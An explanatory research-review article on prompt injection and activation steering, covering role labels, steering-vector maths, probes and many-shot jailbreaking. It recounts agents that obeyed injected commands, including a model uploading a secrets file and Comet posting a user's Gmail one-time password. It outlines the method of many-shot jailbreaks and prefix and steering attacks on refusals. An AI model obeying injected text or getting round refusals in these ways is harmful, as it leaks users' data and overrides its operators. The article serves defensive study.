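# Prompts as Activation Steering, and What That Means for Defending Against Prompt Injection

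## What are prompt injection, the residual stream and activation steering?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker plants instructions in text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. Prompt injection belongs to computer security and activation steering to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. The two are related because planted text and added numbers both affect the vectors that the model computes for each piece of text, and several proposed defences against prompt injection read or edit those vectors.

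### An agent reads a web page

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, access to a command line and a local file of secrets. Then they asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, written as if it came from the user, to send the file to a remote server. Most of the models they tested ignored the command almost every time, but gpt-oss-20b uploaded the file in 26 of 100 attempts.

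The same thing has happened in a commercial product. In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both work at Brave, which makes a competing browser assistant. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user clicked the button to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password, read it in the user's open Gmail account and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity shipped a fix within two days of the report, but Brave was still finding gaps after publishing the details.

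In both cases the model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software around the model strings together the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools have returned. Special marker tokens label each stretch with a role, the source of the text, and the role sets how much authority the text has. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, condensed the documents of several vendors into a ranking, which looks roughly like this for the five usual roles:

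| Role | What the text is | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from the platform or operator | High to full |
| User | The person's request | Medium |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | Low or none, depending on the vendor |
| Reasoning | The model's working before it replies | Low or none, depending on the vendor |
| Tool | Web pages, files, emails, search results | None |

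Reasoning has low authority, meaning that it may not override the user or the operator, but the model still takes it into account. Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning label as marking the model's own text, which it can act on, and the tool label as marking text that the model may use but must never obey.

The labels are tokens too, though, and nothing in a standard model enforces them. Training makes a model less likely to follow text after a tool marker, but the same layers process every token, whatever its label, so there is no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data (Gupta and Tembey, 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*).

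Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text is added, so the database cannot parse that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the fix does not transfer because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and ordinary language has no such grammar. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), where David C gave the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. He wrote that for the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thought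 it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns this into a theorem about models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts: such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, attention (described below) lets untrusted text into the computation that controls behaviour, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of wording one instruction. The theorem rules out perfect prevention in these models, but it doesn't limit how rare a good defence could make successful attacks, which is what matters to someone running an agent.

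### Why an injection is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It is an attack because of what is requested, whereas a prompt injection is an attack because of who is asking. Damianakis and Psounis give examples that are one but not the other. Text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, or makes a translation tool write code, is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training would not forbid either action. The "grandma" exploit, in which a user coaxes forbidden material out of a model by having it play a grandmother, is a jailbreak. If the model has no system prompt, the exploit is not also an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override.

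Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. A web page could contain a command to write malware, and some wording tricks work for both. Security researchers call an injection *direct* when the attacker is the user and tries to override the operator, and *indirect* when it comes through something like a web page. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the same distinction between jailbreaks and injections even for the direct kind. The injected task is one the agent may perform in general, but it is wrong in this case because it conflicts with higher-priority instructions. An agent that resists every jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to injection.

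Findings about jailbreaks may carry over to prompt injection, but that needs separate testing. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that go with harmful requests and with refusals, but injected text may not contain anything that looks harmful. The sentence "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request if it comes from the user, but may be an attempt at theft if it comes from a stranger's email. Because the words are identical, a detector that responds to harmful content has little to go on, and a vector that makes a model refuse more would presumably make it more likely to refuse the request in both cases.

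### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how a transformer, the design behind these language models, works. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens by reading from one token's vector and writing to a later one's. Then a small network, the MLP, works on each token's vector separately.

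Neither step replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total for each token is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is what "activation" means here. With *e* for the token's starting vector, *a* for what attention adds and *f* for what the MLP adds, the activation *h* after three layers is

h = e + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + a₃ + f₃

Suppose a researcher adds another vector *v* to one token's stream after layer 3. Layer 4 then receives h + v instead of h, and *v* stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Because its input has changed, layer 4 also computes a different output, and so does every layer after it. The final vector is the old one plus *v* plus the resulting changes in the later layers' outputs. Attention heads also carry traces of *v* to later tokens that the researcher didn't edit, so an addition at a single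 token can alter a whole reply.

### Adding a vector on purpose

Activation steering uses this deliberately. At a chosen layer the researcher replaces the activation *h* with

h' = h + m·v

where *v* is the steering vector and *m*, the multiplier, sets the strength. A positive *m* pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative *m* pushes it away. Adding the same vector at the same strength to every token steered is constant steering.

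The usual way to find *v* is to subtract averages. A researcher collects texts that show a behaviour and contrasting texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, and takes the average activation of the first set minus that of the second. The result is a difference-in-means vector. Imagine a model with only two numbers per token, and take as the behaviour agreeing with whatever the user has said:

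| | Reply agrees | Reply disagrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Question 2 | (6, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

So v = (3, 1). A new token with activation (2, 2) moves to (5, 3) when m = 1, to (8, 4) when m = 2 and to (−1, 1) when m = −1. The first number differs by 3 in both rows and seems to track agreement. The second differs by −1 in one row and 3 in the other, so much of that difference probably reflects something else about the two questions. Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of such unrelated differences.

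Earlier researchers had run a separate optimisation to find each steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, showed that a single subtraction could produce one. Their technique, activation addition, runs two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts the activations at one layer, scales the difference and adds it in while the model processes another prompt. With that vector added, the model continued the opening "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, put wedding words into more than 90 percent of completions, against about 2 percent without it. The vectors in these experiments are themselves made from prompts, since they are computed from the activations that short texts produce in the model.

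In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so almost everything except the behaviour cancelled out. The researchers added the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and warned about sugar with the vector subtracted. Large multipliers made the writing worse, which limits how strongly the vector can be applied.

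They also combined vectors with system prompts, using 50 test questions per behaviour. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.57 with neither a system prompt nor a vector. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised this to 0.79, the vector alone to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. For sycophancy, the vector did not help on this test (0.63 before, 0.60 after). The prompt and vector may have a larger combined effect on corrigibility because both push along the same direction, or because each works through a different mechanism. We cannot tell which from the model's behaviour alone.

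Both papers are old by now, but researchers still use the method. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls difference-in-means a widely used estimator, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it instead of more elaborate methods because it is simpler and well supported. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same formula and focuses mostly on reducing the work of choosing the layer and the multiplier.

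### Probes and error rates

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the two-number example, weights of 3 and 1 give the agreeing replies scores of 13 and 21 and the disagreeing ones 5 and 9, so a threshold of 11 sorts all four correctly. The new token at (2, 2) scores 8, which is below the threshold, and steering with m = 1 raises its score to 18, which is above it.

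In this toy case, one direction works for both reading and steering, but this isn't always true in real models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of steering as a defence, reports two directions that separated attacks cleanly but didn't change the model's behaviour when added or subtracted. A good probe is evidence that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

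The basic measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For gpt-oss-20b and the file of secrets, it was 26 out of 100. A low rate can understate the risk when an attacker can try again. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2 percent of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions reached their goal. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

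Detectors need other measures, such as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 9, 6 and 3, and three harmless inputs the scores 5, 2 and 1. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On attacks that had succeeded against one Qwen model, Gupta and Tembey measured 0.949 for one detector and 0.637 for another. They scored failed attacks separately because text can contain an injection without the model acting on it, and a detector may be good at spotting injections but poor at spotting whether the model acts on them, or the reverse.

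AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but anyone who deploys the detector also has to choose a threshold. If the detector above flags everything over 4, it catches two of the three attacks and also flags one of the three harmless inputs. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is then 33 percent. Even a low false-positive rate can make a detector impractical when attacks are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found a little over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. On pages drawn at random from that scan, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real injection. A targeted agent will encounter injections more often, but most of what it reads will still be harmless.

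### Two questions

Attention is the only route by which earlier text can affect a later token's residual stream, and it does so by adding vectors to that stream. Every prompt therefore works through added vectors, but the claim that context acts like a *steering* vector is stronger. To test it, one can measure a token's activation with a piece of context present and subtract its activation without that context. The difference is called the prompt effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) explains that a prompt would amount to constant steering only if its effects lay along a single direction and were equally strong at every token. The paper's own measurements are evidence against equal strength. The first question to settle is how far the steering claim holds for ordinary instructions, for many-shot jailbreaking (which fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests)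 and for injected commands.

The other question is what defenders gain. If an injected command pushes activations in a recognisable direction, a probe might detect it, or a defence might subtract the push, as Russinovich tries to do at every token of a tool's output. Unlike an input filter, which is a separate classifier or set of rules that inspects only the text, these defences need access to the model's internals. That access is justified only if they stop more attacks than a filter does, with the same rate of false alarms and the same loss of usefulness. The comparison has to include attacks from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the injection to get past it.

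## Does a prompt change activations the way a steering vector does?

In one sense, every prompt is trivially a form of activation steering. The prompt effect is the difference between a token's activations with and without the instruction, so adding it to the activations without the instruction always gives the activations with it. This holds for any text, including gibberish, so it is no evidence about how instructions work.

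The comparison has content only if the prompt effect is as simple as a constant steering vector. Besides lying along one direction with equal strength at every token, it would have to stay the same for different inputs. In the two-number model, with v = (3, 1), an instruction's effects on three tokens might look like any of these rows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
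| One direction, unequal strength | (6, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Several directions | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, −2) |

For constant steering, the top row would also have to come out the same when the user asks a different question.

### Strength varies from token to token

There is a reason to expect unequal strength before measuring anything. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of content vectors, or *values*, from the tokens before it. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) works out what happens to that average when someone puts extra material in front of the input:

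output = (1 − λ) · (average over the original text) + λ · (average over the added material)

Here λ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the added material. The head computes λ by comparing a *query* from the token receiving the information with a *key* from each earlier token, so λ differs between receiving tokens. Suppose the original text averages 2 in one dimension and the added material averages 10. A token with λ = 0.5 gets 6 instead of 2, while one with λ = 0.05 gets only 2.4. The equation comes from prefix tuning, where the added material is a set of trained vectors, but the algebra is the same for ordinary words. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses the equation to explain that a short prefix has little influence on a long input because the input gets most of the attention.

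In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured the unevenness. They gave a model a prompt with an instruction, saved its answer, and ran that answer through the model again after the same prompt without the instruction. The answer is identical in both runs, so any difference in activations at an answer token comes from the instruction.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the length of the prompt effect at layer 16 varied widely across the tokens of its answer. It was large at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and small at many other tokens. Other traits and models gave similar results. The effect also varies by layer, with some layers contributing almost nothing of their own except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternate with layers that act more broadly. Since a vector's length does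 not depend on its direction, these measurements show that the prompt does not act like a steering vector applied with equal strength at every token, whatever that vector's direction.

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a replacement for the prompt that keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary:

h' = h + m·g(h)·v, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The function *g* is a small probe that computes the steering strength from the token's own activation. With v = (3, 1), w = (1, 0), b = −3 and m = 1, a token at (5, 2) gets strength 2 and moves to (11, 4), while a token at (2, 1) gets strength 0 and does not move. Training used answers in which the prompt had worked, and adjusted *v*, *w* and *b* to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. An alternative version trained the replacement for the prompt to make the prompted answer probable, without trying to match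 the intermediate activations.

In a test of three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), another language model graded each answer for the trait and for coherence. The researchers averaged the trait scores and set the steering strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. All the steering vectors below were trained to match activations, except the difference-in-means ones.

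| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, token-specific strength helps in all three models but still falls well short of the prompt. With a vector at every layer, constant strength does about as well as token-specific strength, and both are close to the prompt or better. Later layers seem to reduce the difference between constant steering and prompting. In Llama-3.2-3B, a constant push at one layer left the activations there further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but in later layers they moved closer to the prompted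 ones, and the push began to show the same uneven pattern across tokens as the prompt. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two interventions worked in the same way.

Results were similar on AxBench, a benchmark that tests 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models and scores them from 0 to 2. On the smaller model, the token-specific version at every layer scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting and 0.178 for difference-in-means, but the gain came with a noticeable drop in the relevance of the answers. On the larger model, the same three methods scored 1.120, 1.075 and 0.322. At a single layer of the larger model, constant and token-specific strengths scored about the same (0.903 and 0.900).

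### How much one direction can carry

Steering was a less successful substitute for prompting on the third benchmark, IFEval, which consists of instructions that a script can check, such as a request for an answer in two sections. Across four models, prompting succeeded in 62 to 86 percent of cases. Token-specific steering succeeded in 55 to 66 percent when applied at one layer, and in 61 to 72 percent when applied at every layer in the version that ignored intermediate activations. For several types of instruction, training to match the activations barely reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction cannot represent those prompts.

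Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because five of the instruction types include an argument, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "sections" cannot distinguish two from three. Without those types, the every-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also shows how much more a sentence can specify than a vector can. The method covers single instructions and cannot yet replace a full system prompt, according to the summary that accompanies *Steer Like the LLM*.

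If one added vector is not enough, what kind of change would be? Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, answered this by comparing two prompts on the same material. They asked a model "What topic is this text about?" and then "What emotion does this text express?" about a large set of stories, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. This gives two clouds of points, one per question, with each story present in both. They then looked for the simplest map that turns the topic cloud into the emotion cloud, trying five families, each of which includes the one before it:

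| Map | What it can do to the cloud |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add one vector to every point |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | Also rotate or reflect the cloud and resize it as a whole |
| Rigid with axis scaling | Also stretch each axis by a different amount |
| Affine | Also mix dimensions, using any matrix |
| Nonlinear | Apply a small neural network |

Translation adds the same vector to every point, which is the same as constant steering at one token. The study covered three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), with three text datasets and three image datasets. The researchers fitted each map on some items and tested it on others. They scored it by how much it reduced the squared error compared with leaving the points unchanged.

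Translation accounted for the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Moving to affine maps added the next largest amount, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear network added little. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs that began from an irrelevant question about the capital of France. Translation accounted for less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of the other two language models.

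On these numbers alone, the steering view does rather well. But a translation leaves something important untouched. Take two stories about careers, a happy one at (5, 1) and a sad one at (5, 2), which are 1 apart. Add (3, 1) to both and they sit at (8, 2) and (8, 3), still 1 apart. In general

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

so adding the same vector to every point changes no distance between them. A model that has to sort stories by emotion needs the happy ones to move away from the sad ones. An affine map can do this. If it adds three times the second number to the first, the stories land at (8, 1) and (11, 2), about 3.2 apart.

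To test whether this matters, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a new story under the topic prompt, replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. If the map captured the effect of the emotion prompt, the stories should group by emotion and the model should name the right emotion. Axis scaling recovered some of the grouping, the affine map was the first to recover nearly all of it, and the nonlinear network gained a little more. The model's answers changed more gradually. Translation alone moved them substantially towards the emotion task, and each richer family of maps brought them closer to what the real prompt produced.

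Adding the same vector to every activation preserves the distances between them, but it can still change the model's answers because later layers are nonlinear. For example, a unit that outputs max(0, x − 5) gives 0 for inputs of both 1 and 3, so the difference between them is lost. If 5 is added to each input, the outputs become 1 and 3. Much of what a successful steering vector does may be to make existing differences affect later layers in this way.

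The experiment covers only the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't test whether strength is equal across tokens. It also covers only plain instructions without worked examples. The nonlinear network was small, and a bigger one might have explained more.

### The same effect for different inputs?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the same translation for every story, and it accounted for a large share of the change, so much of a prompt's effect is the same across inputs. The fitted maps also worked fairly well when the target question was reworded, but they transferred only partly to other datasets.

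Individual cases can vary a lot even when they share a common component. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors built from several types of contrasting prompts. On average, each type of vector shifted the model's preferences in the intended direction, but 29 to 43 percent of samples shifted in the opposite direction. Steering worked better on datasets where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

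*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity to measure that agreement. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the earlier example about agreeing with the user, the two questions gave differences of (3, −1) and (3, 3), which average to (3, 1). Their cosine similarities with the average are 0.80 and 0.89, so the average represents both questions well. If the differences were (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the average would be (1, 1) and both similarities would fall to 0.45.

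A line of theory from Google Research explains why a prompt's effect should depend on the input, and in what form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the point where attention hands its output to the MLP. Let *a* be what a token receives from attention without the context, and *a* + *δ* what it receives with it. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights *W*, so the context changes *Wa* into *W*(*a* + *δ*). One can get the same result without the context by adding to the weights the matrix

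ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives *Wδ*, since aᵀa = ‖a‖², and *Wδ* is exactly what the context contributed. So a context acts like a temporary edit to the model's weights. The edit has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row and responds to a single direction in its input. In blocks with a residual stream, the full formula also adds a vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

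A small example shows how the edit depends on the token. Let *W* leave its input unchanged, with a = (2, 0) and δ = (1, 3). Then ΔW has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and the edited weights turn (2, 0) into (3, 3), exactly as the context would have done. But the same edited weights leave a different token, at (0, 2), unchanged.

Dherin and colleagues confirmed the full formula in a ten-layer transformer trained on a toy regression task, where prompted and edited runs differed by about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extended the proof to the design of Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the edits for different token positions were related in a similar way in every block, but the edits for the last token did not particularly align from one block to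 the next.

This equivalence is an identity, like the subtraction at the start. It holds for any prompt, even in an untrained model with random weights, as Dherin and colleagues point out. They also describe the sequence of edits as a form of gradient descent, the procedure used to train models, but concede that any sequence of additions can be written that way. The equivalence therefore cannot show that prompts are simple, though it does define what an approximation has to get right.

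In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single edit to use for every token. If the edit is a vector, the one with the smallest squared error is the average of the individual *δ* vectors, which is a difference-in-means vector for that instruction. This is only a weak justification for the usual way of computing steering vectors, because the best single vector can still fit poorly. If an instruction pushes three tokens by 6, 0 and 0, the average is 2, which is wrong for all of them. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore also fitted a matrix, and repeated the procedure at each layer. Together, the matrix and vector form an affine correction, the kind of map that Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found they needed.

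On the small model Gemma 3 1B, the share of correct answers was:

| Task | With the prompt | Edited, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100 | 91 |

The edit worked well when the instruction named an operation and badly for capital cities, where each input needs a different answer from memory. On a test of rewriting toxic comments, it reduced toxicity as well as the prompt did, from 90.5 to 6.2 percent, but preserved less of the original meaning. Mazzawi and colleagues also report that recall of the invented facts fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the edit. So even with a matrix, the edit failed the condition that the same change work for different inputs.

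One result points the other way. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) converted weight updates into vectors, applied each vector identically across token positions, and kept nearly the same accuracy, so a constant vector is enough for at least some adaptations.

### Can a prompt copy a steering vector?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation. Intuitively, a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. If a steering vector is added to one of them, there is no reason to expect the result to land exactly on another.

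The proof makes this precise with a function that measures the miss. For two prompts *s* and *s'*, let

g(Θ) = ‖F(s'; Θ) − F(s; Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights, *F* for the activation and *v* for the steering vector. A value of zero would mean that the ordinary prompt *s'* had reproduced the steered state of *s*. If the MLPs use smooth functions, *g* is real-analytic in the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, in the way that x² − 2 is zero at just two points on the whole number line. Mishra and colleagues exhibit a setting of the weights for which *g* is not zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore hit a zero with probability 0, and an earlier result extends this to weights after a finite amount of training.

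The argument covers difference-in-means vectors, which depend on the model's weights. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered state match a natural one at a single token, but the two would almost surely differ at the next token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers, but a test on a model with heavily rounded, four-bit weights also found no matches.

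Mishra and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It succeeded on ordinary activations from three small models. When they steered the activations with vectors for refusal or an evil persona, it found no match even for the first token. When they forced it to choose the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the unsteered answer.

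This theorem implies less than the paper suggests in places, because it concerns only exact matches. It leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered activations to produce the same behavior. Under the theorem, a vector too small to change a single word of output would be just as unreachable by prompting. The theorem also builds on a proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations, yet different prompts often get the same answer. It therefore doesn't contradict, for instance, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats examples and vectors as two ways of shifting a model's belief in a concept.

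Mishra and colleagues' own results show how similarly a model can behave under a prompt and a steering vector. They made models begin their reply to a harmful request with the word "Here". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the attack success rate from 3.8 to 92.8 percent, and steering raised it to 99.0 percent. On a version of the model with extra safety training, which had learned to withstand disturbances to its activations, "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91 percent of the time. This evidence supports their practical conclusion that success with a steering vector does not show that a text attack exists.

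Mishra and colleagues also filled prompts with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. As they added examples, attacks began to succeed, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. They infer that examples and vectors work by different mechanisms. They may be right, but total distance includes every change in the activations. Sixty-four examples change the topic, the style and much else, so the distance could grow even if the examples also moved the activations along the refusal direction.

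### Steering where a prompt acts

A prompt and a constant vector also differ in when they act. A prompt's words stay at the start and affect later tokens only through their stored keys and values, whereas constant steering directly changes the activations of each new token as the model generates it. Several recent methods make steering work more like a prompt.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when editing an existing token could have the same effect on a later token as adding a new one. Suppose the later token gives the existing token a weight of 1 and the added token a weight of 3, and their values are 2 and 6. Together they have a weight of 4 and a weighted average value of 5. If a steering vector could give the existing token that weight and value, the attention head would produce the same output without the added token. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists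 for a single head if some direction changes how well the token's key matches the query without changing the token's value. Otherwise, the weight and value could not be set separately.

A steering vector that matches a prompt's effect on one token may not match it on another, because the other token has a different query. If that token's weights are 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, the average value should be 4, and the vector that produced 5 is wrong. Zhu and Zhu show that the vector still matches for some other queries. For the rest, they give a bound on the error that grows in proportion to the distance from the queries that still match. In OLMo 3 7B, using more prompt tokens or steering more tokens left fewer matching queries and generally led to larger errors. A long system prompt would presumably be hard to replace with a steering vector. The proof also holds the other activations fixed,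 so it does not establish that prompting and steering are equivalent while a model is writing freely.

The behavioural results are still encouraging. Zhu and Zhu applied ordinary difference-in-means vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to a span of five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, with less damage to general ability. Prompting was strong on sentiment, politeness and putting final answers in a box, while steering did better on safety and on leaving the box out. In one example, the steered model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. It is unclear whether the effect persisted because of the stored activations or because the reply began with "Sorry", much as "Here" had led other models in the opposite direction.

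*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors for only a few prompt tokens, learning their strength along with their direction. On AxBench, these vectors outperformed those applied to the whole sequence, and on Qwen2.5-32B they could still work with contexts of about a thousand tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits a token's stored keys and values once, rather than the token itself. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the values and reports that the whole effect came from the middle third of the layers. It also reports that no text produces its edited values, which is the same point Mishra and colleagues make about steered activations.

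A prompt and a steering vector can act in the same place without acting in the same way. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a vector in the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tested this for refusal by freezing the attention weights at every layer, so that the vector could change what information moved between tokens but not where it came from. Performance changed by only 8.83 percent, so refusal steering seems to work mostly by changing the information itself.

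Text, by contrast, affects the output only if the model attends to it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each earlier token's influence on the next word into the attention weight it receives and how strongly its value vector favours that word. In one example where the model followed the user over a conflicting system prompt, attention was concentrated on the user's words, especially in later layers. One text can therefore override another by receiving more attention, a mechanism the refusal vector hardly used.

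### How far each condition holds

A prompt steers some tokens more strongly than others. The attention equation predicts this, and Heyman and Vandeputte found it in every model they tested. Constant vectors at every layer can still produce much the same behaviour, because later layers redistribute their effect. Because the strength is uneven, a defence that subtracts one fixed amount from every token of a web page will correct too much at some tokens and too little at others.

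A single direction is a fair approximation of a prompt's effect for personality traits and simple concepts, where one vector per layer matches or beats a prompt. It is a poor approximation for many formatting instructions and for prompts that change which question the model is answering. An affine map works much better in those cases, at least at the last token of the prompt.

The condition *the same effect for different inputs* holds on average but not reliably for individual inputs. A shared shift explains more of the change than any other component, but a shared vector moves large minorities of inputs in the wrong direction, and edits that replace a prompt can fail when the wording changes. This condition also has the least direct evidence, because most of these studies compared inputs at a single token or tested vectors instead of prompts.

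## Why do more examples in a prompt suddenly change a model's behaviour?

Examples are easier to study than instructions because a researcher can vary how many a prompt contains. Removing an instruction gives a single measurement of its effect, but a prompt can contain one, ten or a hundred examples of the same behaviour. The researcher can vary the strength of a steering vector at the same time to see how the two combine. The best-known case of prompting with many examples is an attack.

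### Hundreds of invented exchanges

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes a jailbreak that needs no clever wording. The prompt contains an invented dialogue in which a user makes one harmful request after another and an assistant complies every time, followed by the attacker's real request. The researchers generated the exchanges with an instruction-following model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They shuffled the exchanges, labelled each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and sent the whole dialogue as one message. The plain version of the attack needed a developer interface, because chat sites such as ChatGPT gave users no way to insert a fake history.

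The attack on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 did not work at all with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting users to producing violent and deceitful content. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, around 128 exchanges were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request. For requests about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. An attacker can therefore ask for something they could not have written an example of.

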